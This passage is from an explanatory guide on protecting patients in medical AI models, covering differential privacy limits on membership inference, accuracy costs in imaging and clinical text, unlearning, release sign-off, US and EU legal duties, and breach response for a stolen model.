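| Patient B's gradient (length 0.5, so unchanged) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
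| Sum | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random noise | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum with noise | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Divided by two patients | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Clipping limits how much any one patient's data can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. Here the noise is as large as the useful signal. With a batch of 1,000 patients, the noise would be no larger, but the sum of the patients' gradients could be hundreds of times larger, which is why private training works better on large datasets.

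Each training step uses some of the privacy budget. The simplest accounting rule adds the losses, so 100 steps at ε = 0.01 give a total of at most 1. Modern accounting methods give a lower total, partly because random batches leave most patients out of most steps. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), for example, included each image in a batch with a probability of 128 divided by the number of training images. With 100,000 images, a given image would miss 99.87 percent of the steps on average.

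In federated learning, the hospital has to add the noise before it sends its update, because if the server adds the noise, it still receives the original update.

### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of all models for which the attack would answer that a patient's record was in the training data. The chance of this answer is the true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. Substituting these into the definition gives:

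TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) states this limit. It applies to each record separately, including the most unusual one, so protecting patients well on average isn't enough if a few are still exposed.

For large ε, the formula can give a limit above 100 percent, which is meaningless. A second limit comes from applying the definition to the answer "not in the training data":

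TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

The full formula in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) uses the lower of the two limits. The table assumes that δ is close to zero, and its last column uses the 1 percent prior from the earlier membership examples.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
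| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who flags someone as a patient in the training data has learned very little, but with ε = 8 the guarantee does not rule out an attack that finds almost every patient in that data.

### Why a large ε can still stop known attacks

Models with a large ε often resist attacks much better than these limits suggest. Lowy and colleagues attribute this mainly to real attackers knowing less than the formal limit allows for. The limit covers an attacker who knows every record except one. A more realistic attacker might know only that the developer picked half of a certain group of patients for training, but not which half.

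Lowy and colleagues calculated how much this uncertainty limits an attacker when a simple private method picks one option from a list. At ε = 7.5, the formal upper limit on an attacker's accuracy in guessing membership was above 99.9 percent. For the less informed attacker, the limit for some groups was 52.5 percent, close to chance. But the simulations used artificial data and didn't involve training a neural network. The protection also weakened as the data became more varied, because outliers are easier to pick out.

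Ziller and colleagues tested a different threat, the reconstruction of training images. They used one of the strongest known attacks, in which the attacker could tamper with the training settings. It recovered every image when the model was trained without differential privacy and none when it was trained with it, even at an ε of a billion or more, where the formal limit on reconstruction was 100 percent. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, because even a tiny amount of noise stopped this attack and barely affected accuracy.

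That is a good argument for adding some noise, but it doesn't show that a large ε makes a model safe. Ziller and colleagues thought membership inference had very little practical relevance, but two of them, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, took it much more seriously in their later work on the *Nature* audit. New attacks can also do better than old ones. When Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned a model's training, a secret entered the attacker's top 100 candidates at ε = 10, which hadn't happened without poisoning. A developer who relies on a large ε should say which attacks the model has resisted, and test it again when researchers publish stronger ones.

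### A patient with ten scans

The "record" in the definition can be one scan or all of one patient's data. Suppose a patient contributed ten scans to a model trained with ε = 1 per scan. Removing the patient means removing ten records, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by up to e. The patient's guarantee is therefore only ε = 10, with a larger δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this guarantee gives no useful limit. To guarantee the patient ε = 1 in this way, the developer would need ε = 0.1 per scan, which takes much more noise.

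Many medical studies report a privacy guarantee for each record, which is weaker than a guarantee for each patient. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* protects each X-ray in a set of 110,525 from 67,205 patients. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a study of private training for medical chatbots, protects each training example and leaves patient-level protection as a possible extension.

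In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used electrocardiograms (ECGs) to study whether training on a patient's old records changes a model's answers about that patient's later ones. For each setting, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models that had trained on a patient's old records with those that hadn't.

When patients returned with a new condition, models trained without privacy protection were more likely to miss it if they had trained on those patients' earlier records. Retaining too much about a patient can therefore harm that patient's care even if nobody attacks the model. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and they occurred in a simulation of clinical use.

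They then trained smaller models with differential privacy at ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With per-record protection, a substantial share of later records was still affected at ε = 1. At the largest values of ε, some of the model's probabilities changed by more than 40 percentage points. With per-patient protection, they found at most two affected later records at any ε in one collection and none in the other.

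Protection per patient was clearly better, but part of the difference could be because these models had fewer records per patient to memorize. To provide this protection, the researchers kept only each patient's most recent training record. In the smaller collection, this cut the training data from 475,512 ECGs to 146,332, which would also have reduced accuracy. A developer can instead keep all the records by clipping each patient's combined gradient. Even then, duplicate entries for one patient under different names would weaken the guarantee, and similarities between relatives could too.

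### The cost in medical imaging

How much accuracy a model loses to private training depends heavily on what it learned beforehand. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers from different starting points on five collections. The figures are AUCs averaged over the five collections and given as percentages, so guessing gives 50.

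| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Everyday pictures, with labels | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Other chest X-rays, trained privately | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| Other chest X-rays, trained without privacy | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

From the best starting point, private training at ε ≤ 1 lowered performance by about 5 points, and relaxing the limit to 9 recovered only about one of them. A hospital with that starting point has little reason to choose the weaker guarantee. If it started from everyday pictures instead, it would lose almost 18 points at ε ≤ 1.

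The best starting point had already been trained on 153,255 X-rays without privacy protection, and the later private training doesn't cover those patients. The model in the third row avoids this problem because it was trained privately from the beginning, with ε = 7.93 for the earlier X-rays, but its performance drops by about another 5 points. All these guarantees are per X-ray. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say that a per-patient guarantee would require sampling and clipping all of a patient's X-rays together.

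Training fewer parameters also helps, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. With LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, the best starting point reached 92.5 on one collection at ε ≤ 1, compared with 94.3 for ordinary training without differential privacy. On another it reached 81.0, compared with 83.5.

Performance can fall far more with small datasets and difficult tasks. Ziller and colleagues tested models on a large collection of radiology images, a small collection of skin images, and a small set of liver scans in which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours. The scores below are percentages. Guessing gives a classification score of about 0, and the outline score measures overlap with the correct outline.

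| ε | Radiology images | Skin images | Liver outline | Tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 (32 for radiology) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| No privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

The radiology model remained fairly accurate at ε = 1. The tumour model performed poorly without differential privacy, and adding it made the model useless, even at ε = 20.

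*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 medical studies, likewise concludes that models can stay clinically acceptable at ε of about 10, especially for imaging, but often lose substantial accuracy near 1. However, ε = 10 gives almost no formal protection against membership inference, so the models with the best clinical results often have the weakest privacy guarantees. The chest X-ray results suggest that good initialisation can avoid much of this trade-off.

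### The cost in clinical text

Private training has reduced accuracy much more on clinical notes. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to 44,778 hospital discharge summaries. They tried direct private training and distillation, in which two larger models are trained privately, each with half the privacy budget. One generates artificial notes, the other scores them, and a smaller model learns from the results.

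The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.521 |
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | – |

The best private model scored only 63 percent as high as the unprotected model, a loss that would be hard to accept in a product. The models had a billion parameters and processed only the first 512 tokens of each summary, so larger and newer models may do better.

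Dufour and Duncan also ran a membership inference attack, which did no better than guessing against any model trained with differential privacy. This is weak evidence that differential privacy protected patients, because the attack had an AUC of only 0.565 against the model trained without it. They did not report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, so the test could have missed a few highly exposed patients.

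### Small groups and rare diseases

Clipping and noise make it hard for a model to learn from a few unusual patients. Suppose a batch contains 200 patients with pneumonia and one with a rare lung disease, and the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of C, the clipping limit. Together, the pneumonia patients can change a parameter by up to 200 times the typical noise, while the patient with the rare disease can change it by no more than the typical noise. This limit protects that patient, but it also keeps the model from learning much about the disease.

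Measured effects on patient groups are mixed. With the best starting point for training, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that privacy at ε ≤ 1 reduced AUC by 5.9 points in the worst-performing age or sex group, compared with 5.1 points overall. The gap between the best and worst age groups grew from 3.9 to 4.4 points, and patients aged 70 or over usually fared worst. When training started from a model that had learned from everyday pictures without labels, AUC fell by 15.6 points in the worst group, compared with 12.5 overall.

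A small gap between groups can mean that a model performs poorly for all of them. The models with no earlier training had the smallest age gap at ε ≤ 1 because they were close to guessing for everyone. Developers should therefore report accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the gap.

There is much less evidence on rare diseases. The chest X-ray study covered only common findings, and Dufour and Duncan used the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes. Within those 50, the private models generally did worse on the less frequent codes. But an F1 score that weights every code equally fell by about the same proportion as the overall score, so the test doesn't show that private training harmed performance more on the rarer codes. The review by Mohammadi and colleagues lists only five studies that checked fairness, and three of them come from a team led by one of the review's authors. A developer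 whose product covers a rare disease will have to measure the effect on those patients directly.

### Why hospitals seldom use it

Moritz Knolle told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy. Ziller and colleagues think worries about accuracy are probably one reason. Aroua and colleagues add that medical products can tolerate less loss of accuracy than most software, because a small drop can make a medical product unsafe.

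Another obstacle is that private training needs more memory and time. A simple version of DP-SGD stores a separate gradient for every record in the batch. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' main model has 49.5 million parameters, so at four bytes per parameter, one gradient takes about 200 megabytes and a batch of 128 takes about 25 gigabytes. LoRA greatly reduces this memory use. Dufour and Duncan's training took 3 hours without privacy protection, 5 to 10 hours with direct private training, and 38 to 49 hours with distillation.

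Hospitals also lack guidance and convenient software. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes DARAH, a project in which hospitals used differential privacy, though for statistical analysis of cancer data. Its researchers found that the software for federated analysis and for differential privacy didn't yet work well together. They also called for more experiments to develop guidelines on trading accuracy for privacy.

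These explanations come from researchers, and a survey of hospitals might find others. Loss of accuracy is now a weaker objection for X-ray models, at least for hospitals that can start from a model trained on similar images.

### Checking a claimed guarantee

A claim that a model "uses differential privacy" means little without the details. A buyer should ask for ε and δ, whether they apply per record or per patient, how the developer calculated them (the accounting method), and whether they cover the data used to train the starting model. Trial runs to choose the training settings also use patients' data, so ε and δ should account for those runs too. Published studies often omit such details. Mohammadi and colleagues list 29 studies that used DP-SGD, but give no accounting method for eight of them.

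The ε should also cover the entire training run. Developers often train for a fixed time and then pick the version that did best on separate test data, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that picking a version from early in the run doesn't lower its ε.

A membership test can disprove a claimed ε but can't prove it. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 with δ near zero, and an attack identifies 2 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If the claim were true, no attack could identify more than about 0.27 percent of members at that rate. So if the test was large enough to rule out chance, the software has a bug or the privacy accounting is wrong. If the attack finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed, so evidence for the claim has to come from reviewing the training code and its settings.

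### Regularization and smaller models

Regularization discourages a model from fitting the details of individual records, for example by penalising large weights. It has little downside and can greatly reduce memorization, as Jebreel and Sánchez found with everyday pictures. Knolle and colleagues compared three types of model that predicted outcomes for emergency patients. For each type, they counted the training records whose predictions changed detectably when the model had trained on that patient.

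| Model | AUC on new patients | Training records affected | Largest change on a patient's later records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.4% | 93.5% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 3.6% | 10.2 points |
| Regularized logistic regression | 82.5% | 0.8% | 1.2 points |

A random forest combines many decision trees, which sort patients into small groups. In this study, a group could be as small as four training records, so one person could noticeably affect the group's prediction. Switching to the neural network would affect far fewer records with almost no loss of accuracy, while switching to logistic regression would lower AUC by about one point. But some of the neural network's later predictions still changed by as much as 10 points, so its low rate of affected records doesn't protect every patient.

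Smaller models may also help, since the number of highly exposed patients rose with model size in the *Nature* audit by Knolle and colleagues. They may lose little accuracy. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues switched from 49.5 million to 27.8 million parameters, AUC changed by an average of 1.7 points, though by as much as 6.6 in one case. They didn't measure whether the smaller models memorized less. Training with LoRA without added noise is another modest measure. Dufour and Duncan's attack still did slightly better than guessing against a model trained this way.

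A developer can verify these measures only by testing the model against particular attacks. The results show how well it resisted those attacks, but they do not put an upper limit on what an attacker could learn about any patient.

### Synthetic data

A developer can train a generator on real records, use it to produce artificial ones, and train the final model on those. This does not protect patients by itself, because generators can copy their training data, as Dar and colleagues showed with medical scans. But if the developer trains the generator with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers anything made from its output.

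So far, private synthetic text has not been good enough to be very useful. In Dufour and Duncan's experiment, a model trained on private synthetic notes had an F1 score of about 0.22 at every ε from 2 to 6, which was worse than a model trained privately on the real notes.

In *SynBench* (2025), a classifier tested on a collection of cancer research abstracts scored 71.7 when trained on the original text and 65.3 when trained on synthetic text generated without differential privacy. When trained on differentially private synthetic text, it scored between 25 and 28 at every ε from 0.5 to 4. Most of the drop therefore came from making the generator private rather than from using synthetic text.

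A buyer can check a private generator's guarantee the same way as any other model's. An ordinary generator has no such guarantee, so the developer can only search its output for copies of training records and run membership tests.

### Removing a patient after training

If a patient withdraws consent, the developer can delete the patient's record from the database, but the trained model may retain information from that record. Removing the record's influence on the model is called machine unlearning.

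The most reliable way to remove a patient's data from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. To reduce the computation this requires, a developer can divide the patients into ten groups, train a separate model on each, and average the models' answers. Removing one patient then requires retraining only one of the ten models, but each model learns from a tenth of the data and may be less accurate.

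Faster methods adjust the existing parameters, for example by training the model to become less confident about the patient's record. These methods are harder to verify because a model can give an ordinary answer about that record and still reveal the patient through a different scan. The best check is to compare the model with several that never trained on the patient, but making those requires the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid.

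Exact retraining can be verified from the training code, the list of records and the logs. Before retraining, the developer has to find all of the patient's records, which is difficult if de-identification removed the link between them. The developer may therefore need to keep a protected list that connects patients to training records, and that list is itself sensitive.

Removing a patient's data from a model can also reveal whose data was removed. Someone who has both the old and new versions can compare their answers about a record, and a large change suggests that the record was removed. Patient-level differential privacy with a small ε reduces this risk, because the model would have been much the same without that patient's data.

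## Deciding whether to release a model and responding to a leak

No test can prove that a model reveals nothing about the patients in its training data, so whoever decides on a release has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable given who will get access. A model may be safe enough to use inside the hospital that trained it but too risky to publish.

### Which results to require, and who signs

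| Test | Result to require | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search for keys, patient files and forgotten copies | None within users' reach | Fix before release |
| Access checks with invented patients | No account retrieves another patient's record | Fix before release |
| Membership inference, patient by patient | No patient whom a realistic attacker could identify with confidence | Retrain, or keep the files and scores from outsiders |
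| Extraction of patient text or scans, for generative models | No private detail that depends on the patient's record being in the training data | Clean the data and retrain |
| Copying through the query interface | A commercial loss the owner can accept | Return less detail, limit queries or rely on contracts |

The owner can accept a failure on the last test, because the loss is mostly theirs, but shouldn't accept a failure on the other tests on patients' behalf. Membership and extraction results require judgment, so the team should write down the limits it will accept before it sees them.

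One named executive should sign off on the release and have the authority to refuse it. Before the executive decides, someone who didn't train the model should sign the test results, and a clinician should confirm that the privacy measures haven't made the model unsafe for any patient group. In Europe, the data protection officer should advise in writing but not make the decision, because the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, requires the officer to be independent.

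### A model that passes on average

In this invented example, an HIV clinic trains a model on data from 8,000 of its patients to predict kidney damage, and wants other hospitals to download it. Everyone in the training data has HIV, so finding out that someone's data was used reveals their diagnosis.

A membership attack can be right only 51 percent of the time on average and still reliably identify some patients. In this example, testing patient by patient picks out 12 people. To check them, the tester trains 400 new models, with each of the 12 patients' records included in 200 models and left out of the other 200. For each patient, the attack flags them in 190 of the models trained with their record and in none of the others. The true positive rate for these patients is therefore about 95 percent. With no false positives in 200 models, the false positive rate could still be as high as about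 1.5 percent.

The table uses that cautious figure. The last column shows the most an attacker could learn if the clinic retrained the model with patient-level differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ near zero. Under that guarantee, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e, or about 2.7.

| Attacker's estimate before the test | After a flag, original model | After a flag, private model |
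|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | At most 2.7% |
| 10% | 88% | At most 23% |

The clinic can't fix the problem by hiding the scores, because anyone who downloads the files can calculate them. It could remove the 12 patients and retrain, but other patients might then become the most unusual in the data, so it would have to repeat the whole test.

Private training also makes the model worse at detecting kidney damage in patients with a rare kidney disease, which nine of the 12 patients have. The private model detects only half of the damage in patients with the disease, while the original detects three quarters. The clinic therefore publishes the private model with a warning not to use it for anyone with the disease. It keeps the original on its own server for staff who can already read the patients' charts.

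### When to repeat the tests

The owner should repeat the privacy tests after any change to the parameters, training data or model size. Adding an output, such as a heat map, or a form of access, such as a phone app, also calls for new tests, even if the parameters stay the same. Changing only the threshold for an alert needs a much smaller check. The owner should retest even an unchanged model when researchers publish a stronger attack.

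Regulators won't necessarily prompt a manufacturer to run privacy tests when it updates a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on some future updates with it in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make these updates without a new application for each one, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. A manufacturer that uses such a plan should include the privacy tests in it.

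### Duties in the United States

US device and health privacy laws apply to AI products, but neither was written to address memorization. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell one has to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, provide security updates, and list the software components.

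The FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and its cybersecurity section lists model theft and inversion among the threats. The FDA put the final version on its secondary list for fiscal 2026, which MedTech Dive describes as documents the agency could finish if resources allowed. Manufacturers should check for a final version before applying. Even final guidance wouldn't bind them as section 524B does.

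HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to hospitals, health insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires them to assess risks to electronic patient information, control access and log system activity. A developer that trains only on properly de-identified records may fall outside HIPAA.

A proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule would require multi-factor login, more encryption and detailed plans for responding to incidents. The US health department has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime.

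### Duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with extraction more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against AI-specific attacks, including attacks on confidentiality. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent body to assess the device.

However, this duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

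| System | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk uses listed separately in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

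The last row may cover some systems sold to public hospitals. A manufacturer should record design changes, because one large update could bring an older product under the Act.

Most of these requirements might still not apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a different part of the Act. The high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission specifically extended them to devices, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The July 2026 amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices.

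The EU's device regulations require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the security measures needed to run it, such as protection against unauthorised access. The GDPR requires security that matches the risk to people's data, a specific legal ground for using health data, and a written impact assessment when the risk is likely to be high. The GDPR duties clearly apply to training records, but they apply to the finished model only if the model itself is personal data.

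### Is a trained model personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained how this applies to AI models. According to EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in that data:

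- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment covers all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, available technology and outside information. Authorities may expect tougher tests for a public model than for one that only employees can use. But the developer must also consider unintended disclosure, so it can't rely entirely on a query interface to protect the files.

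The EDPB lists membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks to test, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. It doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Even so, the HIV clinic would struggle to call its original model anonymous, because the standard applies to each person, whatever the results for the other 7,988 patients.

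Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view of language models five months earlier, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that these models break text into tokens and learn statistical relationships between them, so the stored numbers lack a "direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). On this view, storing a language model isn't processing personal data. People can still ask the operator to give them access to, correct or delete personal data in the system's inputs and outputs.

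*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models that memorize personal data are themselves personal data. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt.

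Hamburg's argument works best for facts that a model infers from general patterns. It works poorly for memorized text, such as the passages from patients' notes repeated by the family-practice model that Ronaghi's team tested. A compressed file also lacks readable names, but that doesn't make it anonymous. VISCHER's approach fits the family-practice model well, since how much that model revealed depended on the prompt. The approach is harder to apply to a stolen model, because the owner doesn't know who will have it or what they will ask.

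The EDPB's opinion carries more weight with European regulators than Hamburg's earlier paper, but courts make the final decision on what the GDPR means. Legislators could also change its definition of personal data. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition in November 2025, but EU governments voted to keep the existing wording in their negotiating position, White reported in October 2026 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until a court or new law settles the question, a developer should treat a model trained on patient records as personal data unless it has documented evidence that the model is not.

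### What counts as a reportable breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. HIPAA defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of identifiable patient information in a way that its privacy rules don't allow and that compromises the information. HIPAA presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

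| Event | Is it likely to be reportable? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals a model that contains no identifiable patient information | No, unless they took patient data with it |
| Someone steals a model that can reveal training patients | Probably under the GDPR; unclear under HIPAA |
| The owner runs a successful membership test internally | Not by itself |
| An outsider identifies real patients through the interface | Possibly |
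| A system prompt leaks with only the developer's instructions | No |
| A system prompt leaks with a patient's details or a working database key | Yes for exposed patient details; for the key, it depends on what it opened and whether anyone used it |

**Stolen models.** HIPAA doesn't specify how to treat patient information held in parameters. After a theft, the organisation has to consider how easily someone could identify patients, who obtained the information, whether they actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. The US health department's guidance on ransomware treats taking control of patient data as acquiring it, even if nobody reads it. By that reasoning, stealing a model that can reproduce patient notes would count as acquiring those notes, even if the thief never tries to extract them. The notification duty covers only unsecured information,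 so it wouldn't apply to an encrypted copy if the thief doesn't have the key.

A membership test authorised by the model's owner doesn't disclose anything to an outsider, but it can show that the model isn't anonymous, which makes a later theft more serious. If an outsider's test succeeds, the owner could argue that nobody broke into anything, but this argument is weak because security under the GDPR includes keeping data confidential. The owner could also argue that the attacker has only a statistical guess, and the strength of that argument depends on how reliable the result is.

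The information may well be health data. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) explains that the GDPR's concept includes data that reveals someone's health, even if it does so only in combination with other data, so being in the HIV clinic's training set would qualify.

An incident label in a public database doesn't create a legal duty to notify anyone. For example, the OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* lists the *Nature* membership study as an "AI Incident" with actual harm, but the classification was AI-generated and the study was an experiment.

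### The response, in order

Suppose an intruder copies the HIV clinic's original model from a backup.

The clinic should **preserve server, cloud and backup logs** by copying them to storage the intruder can't reach, and record when it learned of the incident. Some services delete logs after a few days, and restarting a server can erase evidence in its memory. If the intruder is still active, a second person should start the next step at the same time.

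The clinic should **revoke keys and logins**, including every key the compromised account could read and any account the intruder may have created. Deleting an exposed key from a file isn't enough, as the LiteLLM case showed. The clinic should replace the keys quickly so that clinicians don't lose access to systems they need.

**Establish what the attacker took.** The level of access determines which records to check and which tests to run.

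| What the attacker obtained | Evidence to check | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Accounts, inputs, outputs and number of queries | Membership, extraction and copying within that number of queries |
| Embeddings, explanations or training updates | Database and training-server logs | Whether these identify or reconstruct patients |
| Model files | Storage, backup and download logs | All white-box attacks, with no query limit |

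The clinic should also check whether the backup contained patient records, because those would need a response whatever the model reveals.

After a leak, the owner should test the version that leaked, since retraining can change which patients are exposed and results from the current version may not apply. The owner therefore needs to keep a protected copy of every released version, along with its training code and a list of the patients whose data was used to train it. The clinic already knows about 12 people at high risk, but it should repeat the test with any stronger attacks published since release.

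**Notify.** A company that handles data for a hospital generally has to tell the hospital, which then deals with regulators and patients. These are the main deadlines when the event qualifies as a breach:

| Law | Whom to tell | Deadline | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR | Patients | Without undue delay | Risk isn't high |
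| HIPAA | Patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | Low probability of compromise |
| HIPAA | US health department | With the patient notices if 500 or more people are affected; otherwise within 60 days after the end of the year | Same |

Model tests can take longer than the 72 hours the GDPR gives organisations to report a personal data breach. The GDPR allows an organisation to send what it knows first and add details later, so the clinic shouldn't wait for complete results. The clinic also has to keep an internal record of any personal data breach it decides not to report.

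A European Commission proposal would extend the first deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that the proposal had not changed any GDPR duty by early November 2026.

The notice should explain what an attacker could learn and what they would need to know first. "An attacker who already has your blood test results might work out that you attended our clinic" is more useful than "your data may have been affected". The clinic should contact patients by the method they have chosen, because a letter from an HIV clinic could reveal the diagnosis to someone at home.

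The clinic should close the route the intruder used, then replace the model. It should also check whether inputs that fool the stolen model fool the replacement. If they do, an attacker can keep using the stolen copy to prepare attacks on the replacement.

### Why nobody can recall leaked weights

A hospital can't disable a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password, because its own server checks passwords, while the model runs on the thief's computer. The hospital has no more control over the stolen model than over an openly released one. A court can order a website to remove the files, and police may seize a computer, but other copies may still exist.

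Replacing the model therefore protects future users but doesn't undo the leak for patients. Credit monitoring won't help them either, because it can't detect someone using a model to infer a diagnosis. The possible harm also depends on where they live. In the United States, for example, most health insurers can't charge more because of an existing illness, but life and disability insurers often can.

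The 12 patients at the HIV clinic face the clearest risk, but later attacks could expose others, so the clinic should keep testing the leaked version and tell patients if the results get worse. For these tests, it has to keep the model and the list of training patients, which are both sensitive. It should store them offline, limit who can use them, and set a date to review whether it still needs them.
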